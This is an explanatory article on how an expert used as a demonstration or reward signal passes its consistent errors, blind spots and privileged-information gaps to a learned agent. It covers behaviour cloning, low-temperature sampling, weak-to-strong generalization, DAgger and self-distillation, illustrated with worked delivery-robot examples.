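# Whether an expert used as a reward or training signal passes its biases and blind spots to a learned agent

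## What an expert signal is, and how an expert can be wrong

An agent that learns by copying an expert, or from an expert's scores, usually learns the expert's consistent errors but mostly not its random ones. More training of the same kind does not remove the errors it learned. Training on rewards from the task itself can remove them, but usually only if the agent at some point tries something the expert never does.

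### Agents, rewards and experts

An agent is a system that chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a chatbot. Its policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each available action based on what the agent observes. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives a number called a reward after each step and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The return is the total reward over one attempt at the task. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) gives the example of a maze where every step brings a reward of −1, so the shortest way out has the highest return. Many systems discount later rewards, so that a reward counts for less the longer it takes to arrive. The arithmetic below leaves discounting out.

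An expert is whatever supplies the actions or scores that the agent learns from. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, use the word for both people and algorithms. The word does not imply that the expert performs well. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that demonstrators in practice are often fallible, and that ignoring this limits how well a learner can perform. Other papers call the expert a "teacher", "supervisor" or "oracle", and the learner a "student".

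Many experts are handwritten programs. Factories use tuned controllers, which compute a valve setting or a motor command from a formula with a few adjustable constants. Video games include scripted bots. In navigation research, the expert is often a path planner. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes planners that read the shortest path off a complete map of the environment. A chess engine searches possible continuations and rates the resulting positions with an evaluation function, a formula or program that estimates who is winning.

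People also serve as experts, by demonstrating a task or rating attempts at it. They are slow and expensive, so developers often use a model instead. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) lists language models acting as judges, heuristic rules and human specialists as sources of training labels. A proxy expert is a program or model that stands in for the expert whose judgement the developer wants. Using one adds another source of error, because an agent that copies the proxy perfectly is still wrong wherever the proxy differs from that expert.

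Even when a task has a reward, an expert is often useful because the reward gives the learner very little information. In Go, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out, the reward arrives only at the end of the game, and an agent that starts with random moves has to work out from a single number which of its many moves mattered. An expert can comment on every move. Weihs and colleagues say a main strength of imitation is that the learner depends less on succeeding by chance.

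For other tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) names car driving and conversation as tasks where demonstrations exist but a good reward is hard to design. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) mentions the concept of a good tennis swing.

Algorithmic experts also cost much less to query than people. Once a planner or a controller exists, a developer can query it in a million situations and pay only for the computing time, though that can still be expensive. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that algorithmic experts are often slow and use a lot of memory, which is a reason to train a compact network on their output and deploy the network instead.

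### Noise, bias and blind spots

An expert can be wrong in several ways, which affect a learner differently. Jason Collins' *Noise* explains two of them with a bathroom scale. The scale is noisy if it shows a different weight each time the same person steps on it, and biased if it always reads four kilograms too high. Averaging ten readings reduces the noise but doesn't change the four-kilogram error.

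Here, "bias" means only an error, though the psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained in remarks published by UBS that people also use the word for the mental mechanism behind one. We assess bias separately for each kind of situation. For example, a thermometer that reads two degrees high in summer and two degrees low in winter is biased in both seasons, even though its average error over the year is about zero. A learner that can tell summer from winter will pick up both errors.

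A blind spot is a kind of situation or action that the expert never handles or considers correctly, such as meeting an ambulance for a driver who has never seen one. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that learned to drive in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road it keeps going when it ought to pull over, because streets with and without an ambulance look the same to it. The paper formally defines blind spots for the learner. A situation, as the agent represents it, is a blind spot if the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks identical to the agent. The definition is deliberately asymmetric, since one bad outcome proves a blind spot but no number of good outcomes rules one out. More practice in the same simulator does not help, because the missing feature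 never appears there.

Similarly, a hand-coded expert has a blind spot wherever its author left out a case or ruled out an action.

Blind spots and biases overlap, since an expert that mishandles a situation usually does so the same way each time. They differ in whether the expert's records contain enough information to correct the error. An engineer who notices that a controller always pushes a valve 5% too far can subtract the 5%, but the logs of a program that never opens a door contain no information about what is behind doors.

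### A delivery robot that avoids doorways

In this invented example, a robot carries parcels from a store room to a desk and receives a reward of −1 for each step. In 98% of rounds the corridor is open and the trip through it takes 10 steps. In the other 2% something blocks the corridor, and the robot's sensors detect this from the start. Another route, through a side door, always takes 12 steps, and the robot enters the doorway on the third step. A round ends when the robot reaches the desk or after 60 steps.

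The expert is a hand-coded program. Its author, perhaps worried about swinging doors, wrote it never to move the robot into a doorway. It takes the corridor when it can, but if the corridor is blocked, it waits until the 60 steps run out and the delivery fails. The rest of its navigation works, so if someone places the robot beyond the door, the program guides it to the goal.

The expert's average return is

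$$0.98 \times (-10) + 0.02 \times (-60) = -9.80 - 1.20 = -11.00,$$

and the best possible policy, which uses the door only when it has to, reaches

$$0.98 \times (-10) + 0.02 \times (-12) = -9.80 - 0.24 = -10.04.$$

| Policy | Corridor open (98%) | Corridor blocked (2%) | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | −10 | −12 | −10.04 |
| Hand-coded expert | −10 | −60 | −11.00 |
| Always use the door | −12 | −12 | −12.00 |

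The expert loses 48 steps in every blocked round, or less than one step per round when averaged over all rounds. A robot that always took the door would never fail a delivery, but it would still rank below the expert by average return, even though the expert fails one delivery in fifty.

### Inherited and entrenched errors

An error is inherited if the learner shows it because the expert had it. A learner can also share an expert's error for another reason. Suppose a developer records 100 rounds of the expert and trains a copy on them. There is a 13% chance (0.98 to the power of 100) that none of those rounds had a blocked corridor. If none did and the copy gets stuck at its first blockage, the cause is missing data, and a copy trained on such a recording of a flawless expert would also have gotten stuck. To show that the error was inherited, the developer would have to swap in an expert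 that does use the door, keep everything else the same, and see the error go away.

An inherited error is entrenched if further training under the same scheme does not remove it. For one simple kind of learner, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, work out exactly which errors these are. The learner predicts a number from $d$ inputs by fitting a linear formula to $n$ examples, and a teacher supplies the labels. The teacher's coefficients are off by a fixed amount $\delta$ (the bias), and each label also carries random noise with variance $\tau^2$. The learner's expected squared error, over and above that of a perfect predictor, is then

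$$\delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta + \frac{\tau^2 d}{n-d-1},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the inputs vary together. The number of examples appears only in the noise term. With the values from their simulation (five inputs, $\tau^2 = 0.7$) the noise term falls from 0.167 at 27 examples to 0.014 at 250, while the bias term stays at 0.238 for good. A biased teacher can still be worth having when data are scarce. In the same simulation its labels beat the real outcomes, which were noisier, up to 18 examples.

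Sudjianto and Burakov found much the same pattern in real data. They trained language-model students on consumer complaints about credit cards to predict whether the company would pay monetary relief. The student trained on 64,000 probabilities from an older statistical model had practically the same cost of wrong decisions as that model (89.6 against 90.0 per 1,000 complaints). A student of the same design trained on what the companies had actually done had a cost of 82.7. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the size of the gap between the two students is uncertain. These are also one-off predictions, whereas an agent's errors change which situations it meets next, and the formula has no term for that effect.

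However, a learner does not inherit every bias. Li and Cai prove, for linear learners and squared error, that a learner inherits only the part of an expert's error that it can represent. They construct two cases in which the experts have the same average squared error of 5, but the learner ends with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the large error lies along a direction the learner can express. An expert might, for example, steer slightly left on even dates and slightly right on odd ones. This error is systematic, but a learner that does not receive the date as an input sees it as noise and, over enough days, learns to steer straight. A robot would still inherit the doorway rule, because any robot able to use the door can also represent "never use the door".

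### Four routes into training

An expert's signal can reach a learner in four ways. Developers often combine them, and *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* describes imitation followed by reinforcement learning as common practice.

- The learner copies the expert's actions. The developer records what the expert observed and what it did, and trains the policy to predict the action from the observation, typically by raising the probability that the policy gives to the expert's choice. This is behaviour cloning. For the delivery robot, a recorded blocked round consists of sixty examples that all say "wait".

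- The expert scores the learner. Here the learner acts for itself and the expert supplies the reward. That may be a person's approval or disapproval, or an engine's estimate of the position. It may also be an agreement reward, which the learner receives for choosing what the expert would have chosen. Under an agreement reward the robot forgoes reward for stepping into the doorway, the one step that could save a blocked round.

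- A reward is learned from the expert, and the learner then trains on that reward. In inverse reinforcement learning the developer looks for the reward function that best explains the expert's behaviour. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed, since several reward functions can lead to the same best policy. The delivery expert's behaviour fits a program with a missing case, and it fits a large hidden fine for entering doorways just as well. Developers can also fit a reward model to the judgements of people, or of other models, about which of two results is better.

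- The expert guides a learner whose reward comes from the task. It may steer for the first part of each round, or propose an action that the learner can accept or correct. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, compare five methods of this family. In their own, the learner's memory stores the action that the agent really executed and the reward that really followed, never the expert's opinion of what it should have done, so the expert's level is no upper limit. For the delivery robot this means that one trip through the door in a blocked round would enter the memory as 12 steps instead of 60. The expert will never lead it through that door, so the first trip has to come from the learner's own exploration.

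## Copying an expert's actions: which errors pass on and which average out

Behaviour cloning treats the expert's recorded choices as the right answers. Write $\pi_E(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the learner's probability, where $\theta$ stands for the adjustable weights of its network. Training minimises the loss

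$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E,\; a \sim \pi_E(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $d_E$ describes how often the expert gets into each situation. The loss splits into two parts:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_E}\Big[H\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\big) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the expert is, and the learner can't change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the expert's, and it is zero only when they are equal. So the policy with the lowest loss is the expert's own, including every mistake at its original frequency. The formula does not include the task's reward.

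In the delivery robot example from the previous section, more data makes the copy more likely to repeat the expert's error. Each blocked round adds sixty copies of the same example, labeled "wait". Suppose the robot has five actions, and the learner estimates probabilities by counting, starting from one imaginary example of each action. After one blocked round, it assigns a total probability of 4/65, or about 6%, to the four actions other than waiting. After a thousand recorded rounds, about 20 of them blocked, that probability falls to 4/1205, or about 0.3%.

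### Random slips and the most probable action

Now suppose that at every step a program takes the right action with 90% probability and each of the four wrong actions with 2.5% probability. A perfect copy has the same probabilities. If the copy draws its actions from them, it makes mistakes as often as the program did and completes a ten-step trip without a mistake only 35% of the time. It makes no mistakes if it always takes the most probable action instead.

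A setting called the temperature, $\tau$, covers the range between these two ways of acting. It raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to one. At $\tau = 1$ nothing changes. At $\tau = 0.5$ this copy's slip rate drops from 10% to 0.3%, and near zero the slips disappear. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if a single expert errs uniformly at random, a copy of that expert outperforms it at any sufficiently low temperature.

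However, low temperature also makes frequent errors worse. If an expert takes the same wrong turn at a junction on 60% of its visits, the low-temperature copy takes it every time. If the expert takes it on 40% of its visits and otherwise goes the right way, the copy never takes it. Such a copy therefore picks up an error when it is the expert's most common choice in that situation. The doorway rule is the extreme case, because the program always follows it.

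### Chess models that outplay their sources

If $k$ experts each label an equal share of the examples, the policy with the lowest loss is the plain average of their action probabilities. This policy earns the average of the experts' rewards, so it can't beat the best of them. Zhang and colleagues show that sampling from it at a low temperature produces something like a majority vote, which can outperform the best expert.

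They tested this on chess by training transformers with 50 million parameters on human games from the website Lichess. From a collection of about a billion games, they kept only those by players rated below a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received the games as text, with no picture of the board and no rules. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.

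At a temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but at temperature 1 they did not surpass the players they learned from. The improvement came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

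The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its sources. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. They found that players' moves in common positions were less varied at each higher cap. This evidence comes from only three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. But the explanation matches the theory. Stronger players would make fewer random errors for a vote to remove, and more of their remaining errors would be shared.

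The researchers also say that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert would think of. A move can win the vote only if some player in the data was already making it fairly often.

In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 on text from simulated experts who had partial and partly false knowledge of a set of facts about fictional people and places. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had independent false beliefs about the rest, the model still answered over 80% of questions correctly. The false answers were scattered over many names, so the true one was usually the most common. At temperature 1, where the model samples answers in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them, it was only about as accurate as one of its experts.

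Real people who don't know a subject often have the same misconceptions about it, and then a vote confirms the misconception. Abreu and colleagues find that a model can still outperform all its sources if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they derive the condition

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0,$$

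where $r_x$ is an expert's expected reward on question $x$ and $g$ is the share of the training data on that question that comes from each expert. In other words, the better expert on a question has to be the one who supplies more of the data on it. In their experiments, with enough experts who mostly kept to their own fields, the model came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

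Recordings of agents can easily fail this condition. Suppose a developer pools one blocked round from each of ten delivery programs, nine of which use the side door while the tenth waits. In the store room, the nine each contribute one example of setting off for the door, and the tenth contributes sixty examples of waiting. The most probable action is still to wait, because the loss gives every step equal weight and a stuck program produces many steps. The developer would get the opposite result by giving each program equal weight or by leaving out failed rounds.

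### When a biased teacher is worth copying

Sudjianto and Burakov's formula for linear learners, introduced in the previous section, also gives the amount of data at which a biased teacher stops being useful. Call its bias term $B$; $\tau^2$ is again the variance of the teacher's noise, not the temperature above. A learner with $d$ inputs that trains on $n$ real outcomes instead has no bias term, and its excess error is

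$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in those outcomes. The teacher's labels are better only while

$$n < d + 1 + \frac{d(\sigma^2 - \tau^2)}{B}.$$

For example, with ten inputs, outcome noise of 1, teacher noise of 0.25 and a bias term of 0.05, the threshold is $11 + 10 \times 0.75 / 0.05 = 161$ examples.

Sudjianto and Burakov also calculate the error of a learner trained on a weighted mix of the two kinds of label. If the noise in one kind is independent of the noise in the other, the best weight for the teacher's labels in this example falls from 74% with 31 examples to 16% with 1,011.

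| Examples | Outcome labels only | Teacher labels only | Best mix | Teacher's weight in best mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.500 | 0.175 | 0.130 | 74% |
| 61 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.067 | 67% |
| 161 | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 50% |
| 1,011 | 0.010 | 0.053 | 0.008 | 16% |

With 161 examples, the two kinds of label have the same error when used alone, and an equal mix has half that error. A developer should therefore give a biased teacher less weight as outcomes accumulate, with the best weight approaching zero.

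The kind of label can also matter more than the kind of network. In a test on credit card complaints, Sudjianto and Burakov froze a small language model and trained only a simple classifier on top of it, using what the companies had actually done as labels. The classifier's wrong decisions cost 4.2 less per 1,000 complaints (95% interval 0.9 to 7.6) than those of a student model that could adapt the same language model but learned from the older statistical model's probabilities.

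### Strong students of weak teachers

In the cases so far, the copy loses random errors and keeps consistent ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) appeared to show something more hopeful in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper from OpenAI. They trained small language models on true labels and had them label new examples, then trained much larger models, up to GPT-4, on those new labels. The large models never saw a true label for the task during this training, but made fewer errors than the small models in nearly every setting.

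The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on true labels. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that performs as if it had seen the true labels scores 1.

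- Across 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap.
- On chess puzzles the result was near zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size.
- For reward models, which predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

The students still copied many of their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, plain training on the teacher's labels should end in perfect imitation and a score of zero. They saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the teacher. Its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have gained about 15 percentage points of recovered gap on the language tasks and about 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires true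 labels.

Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to memorise them. Adding a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher, reduced the copying further. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this term raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

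A theory of which errors the student drops followed about five months later. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a student that predicts a number and minimises its squared distance from the teacher's labels. Imagine all the prediction rules that the student can express as points on a flat sheet. The teacher's rule may lie above the sheet, and training moves the student to the point on the sheet directly below it. If the true rule lies on the sheet, Pythagoras' theorem gives

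$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{teacher's error} - \text{misfit},$$

where the misfit is the squared distance that remains between student and teacher after training. Suppose the teacher's rule is off by 3 units in a direction along the sheet and by 4 units straight up. Its squared error is 25. The student can't follow it upwards, so the misfit is 16, and the student ends with an error of 9.

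The proof requires that the student's possible rules form a convex set, so that any weighted average of two of them is also available, and that the true rule is in that set or very near it. Training only the last layer of a pretrained network meets the first condition. In experiments, Charikar and colleagues found that the improvement closely matched the misfit, which also gives a developer with several weak teachers a way to choose among them.

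This agrees with a result by Sudjianto and Burakov for linear learners, where the student's bias contains only the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent. The theory also explains why Burns and colleagues expected unlimited data to remove the advantage. A large network trained without restriction can represent nearly any rule, including the teacher's, so the misfit eventually shrinks to zero. With finite data and few passes through it, the network first learns what fits easily with what it has already learned, and learns the teacher's odd mistakes later. The advantage comes from stopping training before the network has fully copied the teacher.

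Even an error that the student can't represent slows learning slightly. Sudjianto and Burakov show that it stays in the labels as extra noise, so the student needs more examples to reach the same precision.

Later theoretical work mostly shows that the same conclusion holds under broader conditions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to cross-entropy, the loss used in behaviour cloning. When the set of rules a student can learn is not convex, they get a similar result for averages of $k$ students, with an additional error that vanishes as $k$ grows. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error. It traces the main limitations to the weak teacher and the training objective, and recommends against training the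 student for too long.

This gives little reason to expect a stronger network to drop the doorway rule. The rule is short and consistent, so a stronger network should learn it sooner. Burns and colleagues raise a similar worry about human teachers. The large models they tested had no practice in imitating small language models, but future models will have read enormous amounts of human writing and may find human errors very easy to predict. The tested models had also seen human answers to similar questions in pretraining, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

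### An expert's choices can be wrong for the copy

A choice that is right for an expert can be wrong for a learner with different abilities. For example, the open-source project Leela Chess Zero trained Chessformer, a chess network from 2026, to predict how often a search through possible continuations had visited each move. Chessformer itself plays without searching, choosing each move from a single pass through the network.

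*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) identifies two problems with training a network to copy a search's visit counts. Visit counts record how often the search explored each move, which is only a rough guide to the move most likely to win for a player who can't search. The training positions also come from games played with search, and the weaker network reaches different positions when it plays alone.

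Earlier work on a smaller network of the same family as Chessformer found that the inner layers often identify a winning move, which the last layers then replace with a safer one. In tests, when Chessformer failed a puzzle, the winning move was its second choice in 71% of cases. Always taking the most probable action removes random slips, but in these cases it also discards the winning move. Later training on the results of games against itself recovered many of these moves, but no solution to which the network had given a probability below about 5% before this training.

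### Copies that lose their way

A copy can also do much worse than its expert. The standard example is NetHack, a dungeon game that can last tens of thousands of steps. AutoAscend, a hand-coded bot, won a NetHack competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, where rule-based programs had over four times the median score of neural networks. Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, recorded many of the bot's games and trained networks to copy it. Their best copy more than doubled the median score of earlier networks trained from recordings alone, but fell short of the bot. They found that scaling up alone would not close the gap.

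The bot did not have whatever weakness caused the copies' low score, so they did not inherit it. They may still have inherited the bot's own errors, since a poor copy can have both kinds.

Small slips that build up are a common cause of such shortfalls. Behaviour cloning trains only on situations the expert reached, so a slip may take the copy somewhere its training gives little guidance, which makes another slip more likely. Suppose a copy slips on 1% of steps in a 60-step task. It loses 0.6 steps on average if it recovers immediately each time, but about 15 if it never recovers from the first slip. Without recovery, the loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length, as long as slips are rare.

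DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, addresses this by asking the expert about the learner's situations. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011. It works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the learner on all of it, and go back to step 2.

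The data now include the learner's own mistakes and the actions the expert would take to recover from them. A planner or a scripted bot can supply these actions at any time, but a person has to judge situations out of context, often thousands of them.

DAgger removes the mismatch between the situations in training and those in use, but the same expert still provides the labels. If the delivery robot wanders up to the side door in a blocked round, the program labels staying out of the doorway as the correct action. If the robot gets through by accident, the program's labels are correct from there on. After enough iterations of DAgger, the robot would have learned the whole route through the side door except the necessary step into the doorway.

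### Teachers led astray by student errors

DAgger also assumes that the expert gives good answers in the situations the learner reaches. A path planner usually does, since it computes a fresh route from any position. A language model acting as the expert may not, because errors in the text it is continuing affect what it writes next.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measures this effect on mathematics problems. In on-policy distillation, a close relative of DAgger for language models, the student writes a solution and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next word or word fragment. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and the teacher 4 billion. The researchers cut each student solution at eight points, from the beginning to seven-eighths of the way through, and had the teacher finish the solution 16 times from each point.

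On 85 problems that the student had failed but the teacher could usually solve from scratch, the share of correct teacher continuations fell from 0.82 to 0.29 as the researchers kept more of the student's faulty reasoning. On solutions that the student got right, the teacher's share stayed at 0.93 or higher, so length did not cause the drop. When the researchers kept the most faulty reasoning, half of the teacher's failed continuations ended in the student's exact wrong answer, up from 8% when they kept the least. The researchers estimate that about a third of all the training signal came from points where the teacher would rarely have reached the right answer.

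The teacher could still recognise the errors when asked. Between 73% and 81% of the errors it flagged were real, according to another model that had the correct answers, and this share hardly changed however badly the teacher did at continuing. The teacher was therefore given the correct answer and asked to write a critique of each failed solution. The student used the critique to rewrite its solution from the last error onwards, then trained on the rewritten part without seeing the critique. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 54.7%, compared with 50.1% under ordinary on-policy distillation. A smaller student reached 38.9%, compared with 34.8%.

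When an agent learns a task with several steps, its success seems to depend on how much of its own work the teacher has to continue from. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) trained language-model agents on four sets of tasks, including online shopping and household chores in a text-based simulation. They varied separately who had taken the earlier steps and who began writing the current one. The success rate was highest in 10 of 12 comparisons when the student took the earlier steps and the teacher wrote the whole next step, which is the arrangement closest to DAgger. It was lowest in all 12 when the student had also begun the current step and the teacher's guidance had to continue from the student's words. With one 8-billion-parameter model on the shopping task, the success rate was 73.3% in the first arrangement and 58.9% in the second.

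The difference arose because the teacher did worse when it had to complete a step the student had begun. In situations where the student had left an error uncorrected, the same teacher model chose an appropriate next step 80% of the time when it wrote the whole step itself, but only 56% of the time when it had to keep the student's reasoning and half of the student's command. But students recovered from mistakes best when they were trained on the teacher's responses to examples that began from the student's earlier steps. Over 80% of those examples contained an uncorrected error, compared with fewer than 20% of those that began from the teacher's earlier steps. Gao and colleagues also gave the teacher written advice about each task but never showed it to the student, so the student had to learn to act on advice it didn't have.

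## Experts that know more than the learner can see

The written advice in Gao and colleagues' experiments is an example of privileged information, which is anything the expert can use but the learner can't observe. Other examples are a full map, the positions of hidden objects, and the solution to a problem. Privileged information makes an expert stronger and often easier to build, since a planner with a complete map needs no camera. But a learner that copies such an expert can do badly even if the expert never makes a mistake. Researchers call the resulting loss in performance the imitation gap.

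### A goal behind one of two doors

Suppose the delivery robot has a parcel for someone who is equally likely to be in the left room or the right room. Each room is 5 steps from the start, and the doors are closed. A board near the start shows which room the person is in, and reading it takes one step. The expert is a program with access to the building's register, so it always walks straight to the correct room and gets a return of −5.

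In half of the expert's recordings the robot goes left at the start, and in the other half it goes right. It never reads the board. The learner can't see the register, so all the recordings look the same to it at that point. The policy with the lowest loss therefore goes left with 50% probability, goes right with 50% probability, and never reads the board. If the robot picks the wrong room, it has to walk 5 steps back and 5 steps to the other room, 15 in all. Its average return is

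$$0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times (-15) = -10,$$

while a robot that read the board first would get −6 every time.

Even −10 is optimistic, because no recording shows what to do in an empty room. DAgger would solve that part, since the expert would label walking back as the correct action. But at the start, the expert would still answer "left" or "right" and never "read the board". More recordings don't help. Neither does a low temperature, because a robot that always goes left is also wrong half the time.

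The expert is right not to read the board, because reading it would use up a step and the expert already knows what is on it. An agent that copies the expert also skips the board, so it ends up with a blind spot that the expert doesn't have.

### Averaging over what the learner can't see

Weihs and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If $o$ is what the learner observes in situation $s$, and the learner can represent any policy based on its observations, then perfect imitation gives

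$$\pi_{\text{copy}}(a \mid o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_E(a \mid s) \,\big|\, o\big].$$

The copy's probability for each action is the expert's probability, averaged over all the situations that look the same to the learner.

An average of two good plans can be a very poor plan. In one of their examples, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The expert knows which end and walks there. The learner sees only the nearest cells, so it should pick a direction, walk until it sees that end, and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the average of "always left" and "always right" is a coin toss at every step. If the corridor extends 10 cells each way and the learner sees one cell ahead, it can see an end after 9 steps in one direction. A copy that tosses a coin at every step needs 81 steps on average. With the rest of the walk included, the sensible plan takes 19 steps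 on average and the copy takes 91. (This assumes that the expert labels situations from random wandering, and that the learner remembers an end it has already seen.)

Weihs and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version of this task. They paired students that could see a fixed distance with teachers that could see equally far or farther, and trained each pairing 25 times. Students did nearly as well as possible when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did, but much worse when it saw even slightly farther. The largest differences in viewing distance did not always produce the worst students.

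### Teachers that have the answer

Something similar happens in self-distillation, where one copy of a language model gets a problem together with its solution and acts as the teacher. Another copy gets only the problem and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word.

*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how giving a 7-billion-parameter model the solution changes its reasoning on 100 mathematics problems. The model used words of doubt such as "wait" and "maybe" about 180 times per answer without the solution and about 9 times with the full solution.

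They then trained the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either with or without access to the solution. Training on answers written without the solution changed its scores little. Training on answers written with the solution reduced its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 54.8% to 20.2%, and on the easier MATH500 test from 92.2% to 65.5%. The model seems to need to express doubt in order to notice a mistake and try another approach, and a teacher that has the solution rarely needs to do this.

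To test whether the missing expressions of doubt were a cause of the decline, Kim and colleagues penalised the same words during ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores fell again, though less than under self-distillation.

Self-distillation does less harm when the problems are alike. On chemistry questions, earlier researchers had found that it shortened answers and raised accuracy. Kim and colleagues point out that the training and test questions all came from the same six types. In their own experiments on mathematics problems, self-distillation raised the training score quickly with up to 128 problems but began to fall behind reinforcement learning at 512. It also did worse than the original model on unseen problems.

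*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined two such methods on code, science, tool use and mathematics. The reported gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. They came largely from overfitting, or from transferring reasoning habits the model already had, rather than from good use of the privileged information.

### When hidden information does no harm

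An expert can have privileged information without causing an imitation gap. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) state in *RAIL* that the gap is zero if, given what the learner observes, the expert's action doesn't depend on anything else the expert observes. For example, a planner may have a map of the whole building, but if the learner can see the goal across an open hall, the map doesn't change which direction the planner chooses.

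The learner can also use its memory. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) covers the case where the learner's history contains everything the expert knew. The bound on the learner's loss then grows with the square of the task's length, as in ordinary imitation.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows that a weaker condition can be enough. Hidden information may influence the expert's action as long as it does not also affect the outcome in some other way. Information that does both is an unobserved confounder.

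In one example, a learner studies drivers from drone footage of a motorway. Each driver watches the tail light of the car in front, but the drone records only speeds and positions. In a simplified model where every quantity is 0 or 1, a driver who sees the light always earns a reward of 1. In the recordings, the driver takes each of the two possible actions half the time, whatever the speeds and positions are. A learner that reproduces this optimal driver's frequencies exactly earns only 0.5 on average.

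The robot with two doors could have done better by reading the board. In the tail-light model, no policy based on speeds and positions earns more than 0.5, so the learner needs another sensor. If the light influenced drivers but had no effect on the reward, copying would work, because the copy would act at different times from the driver but earn the same reward.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a test on a causal diagram, which shows what influences what. Imitation is guaranteed to match the expert's reward if and only if the learner can observe a set of factors that blocks every hidden link between action and reward. Even when a diagram fails the test, the frequencies in the data sometimes make imitation possible. Either way, a developer has to know what the expert was looking at, and recordings of actions alone may not show that.

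### Imitating only where the learner can follow

When the task provides a reward, the learner can use it to learn what the expert doesn't demonstrate. Weihs and colleagues argue that training with imitation first and reward afterwards, the usual order, can make things worse, and they illustrate this with a task called Poisoned Doors.

The agent faces at least three doors. The first needs a long code that the agent doesn't know, and pays 1. One of the others, chosen at random each round, pays 2, and all the rest pay −2. The expert knows which door pays 2 and opens it. With four doors, a copy chooses at random among the three without a code, and its average reward is

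$$\frac{2 - 2 - 2}{3} = -\frac{2}{3}.$$

The learner's best policy is to find the code by trial and error and then always use the first door. Imitation trains the learner to ignore that door, so it would have to unlearn the expert's habit before it could start searching for the code.

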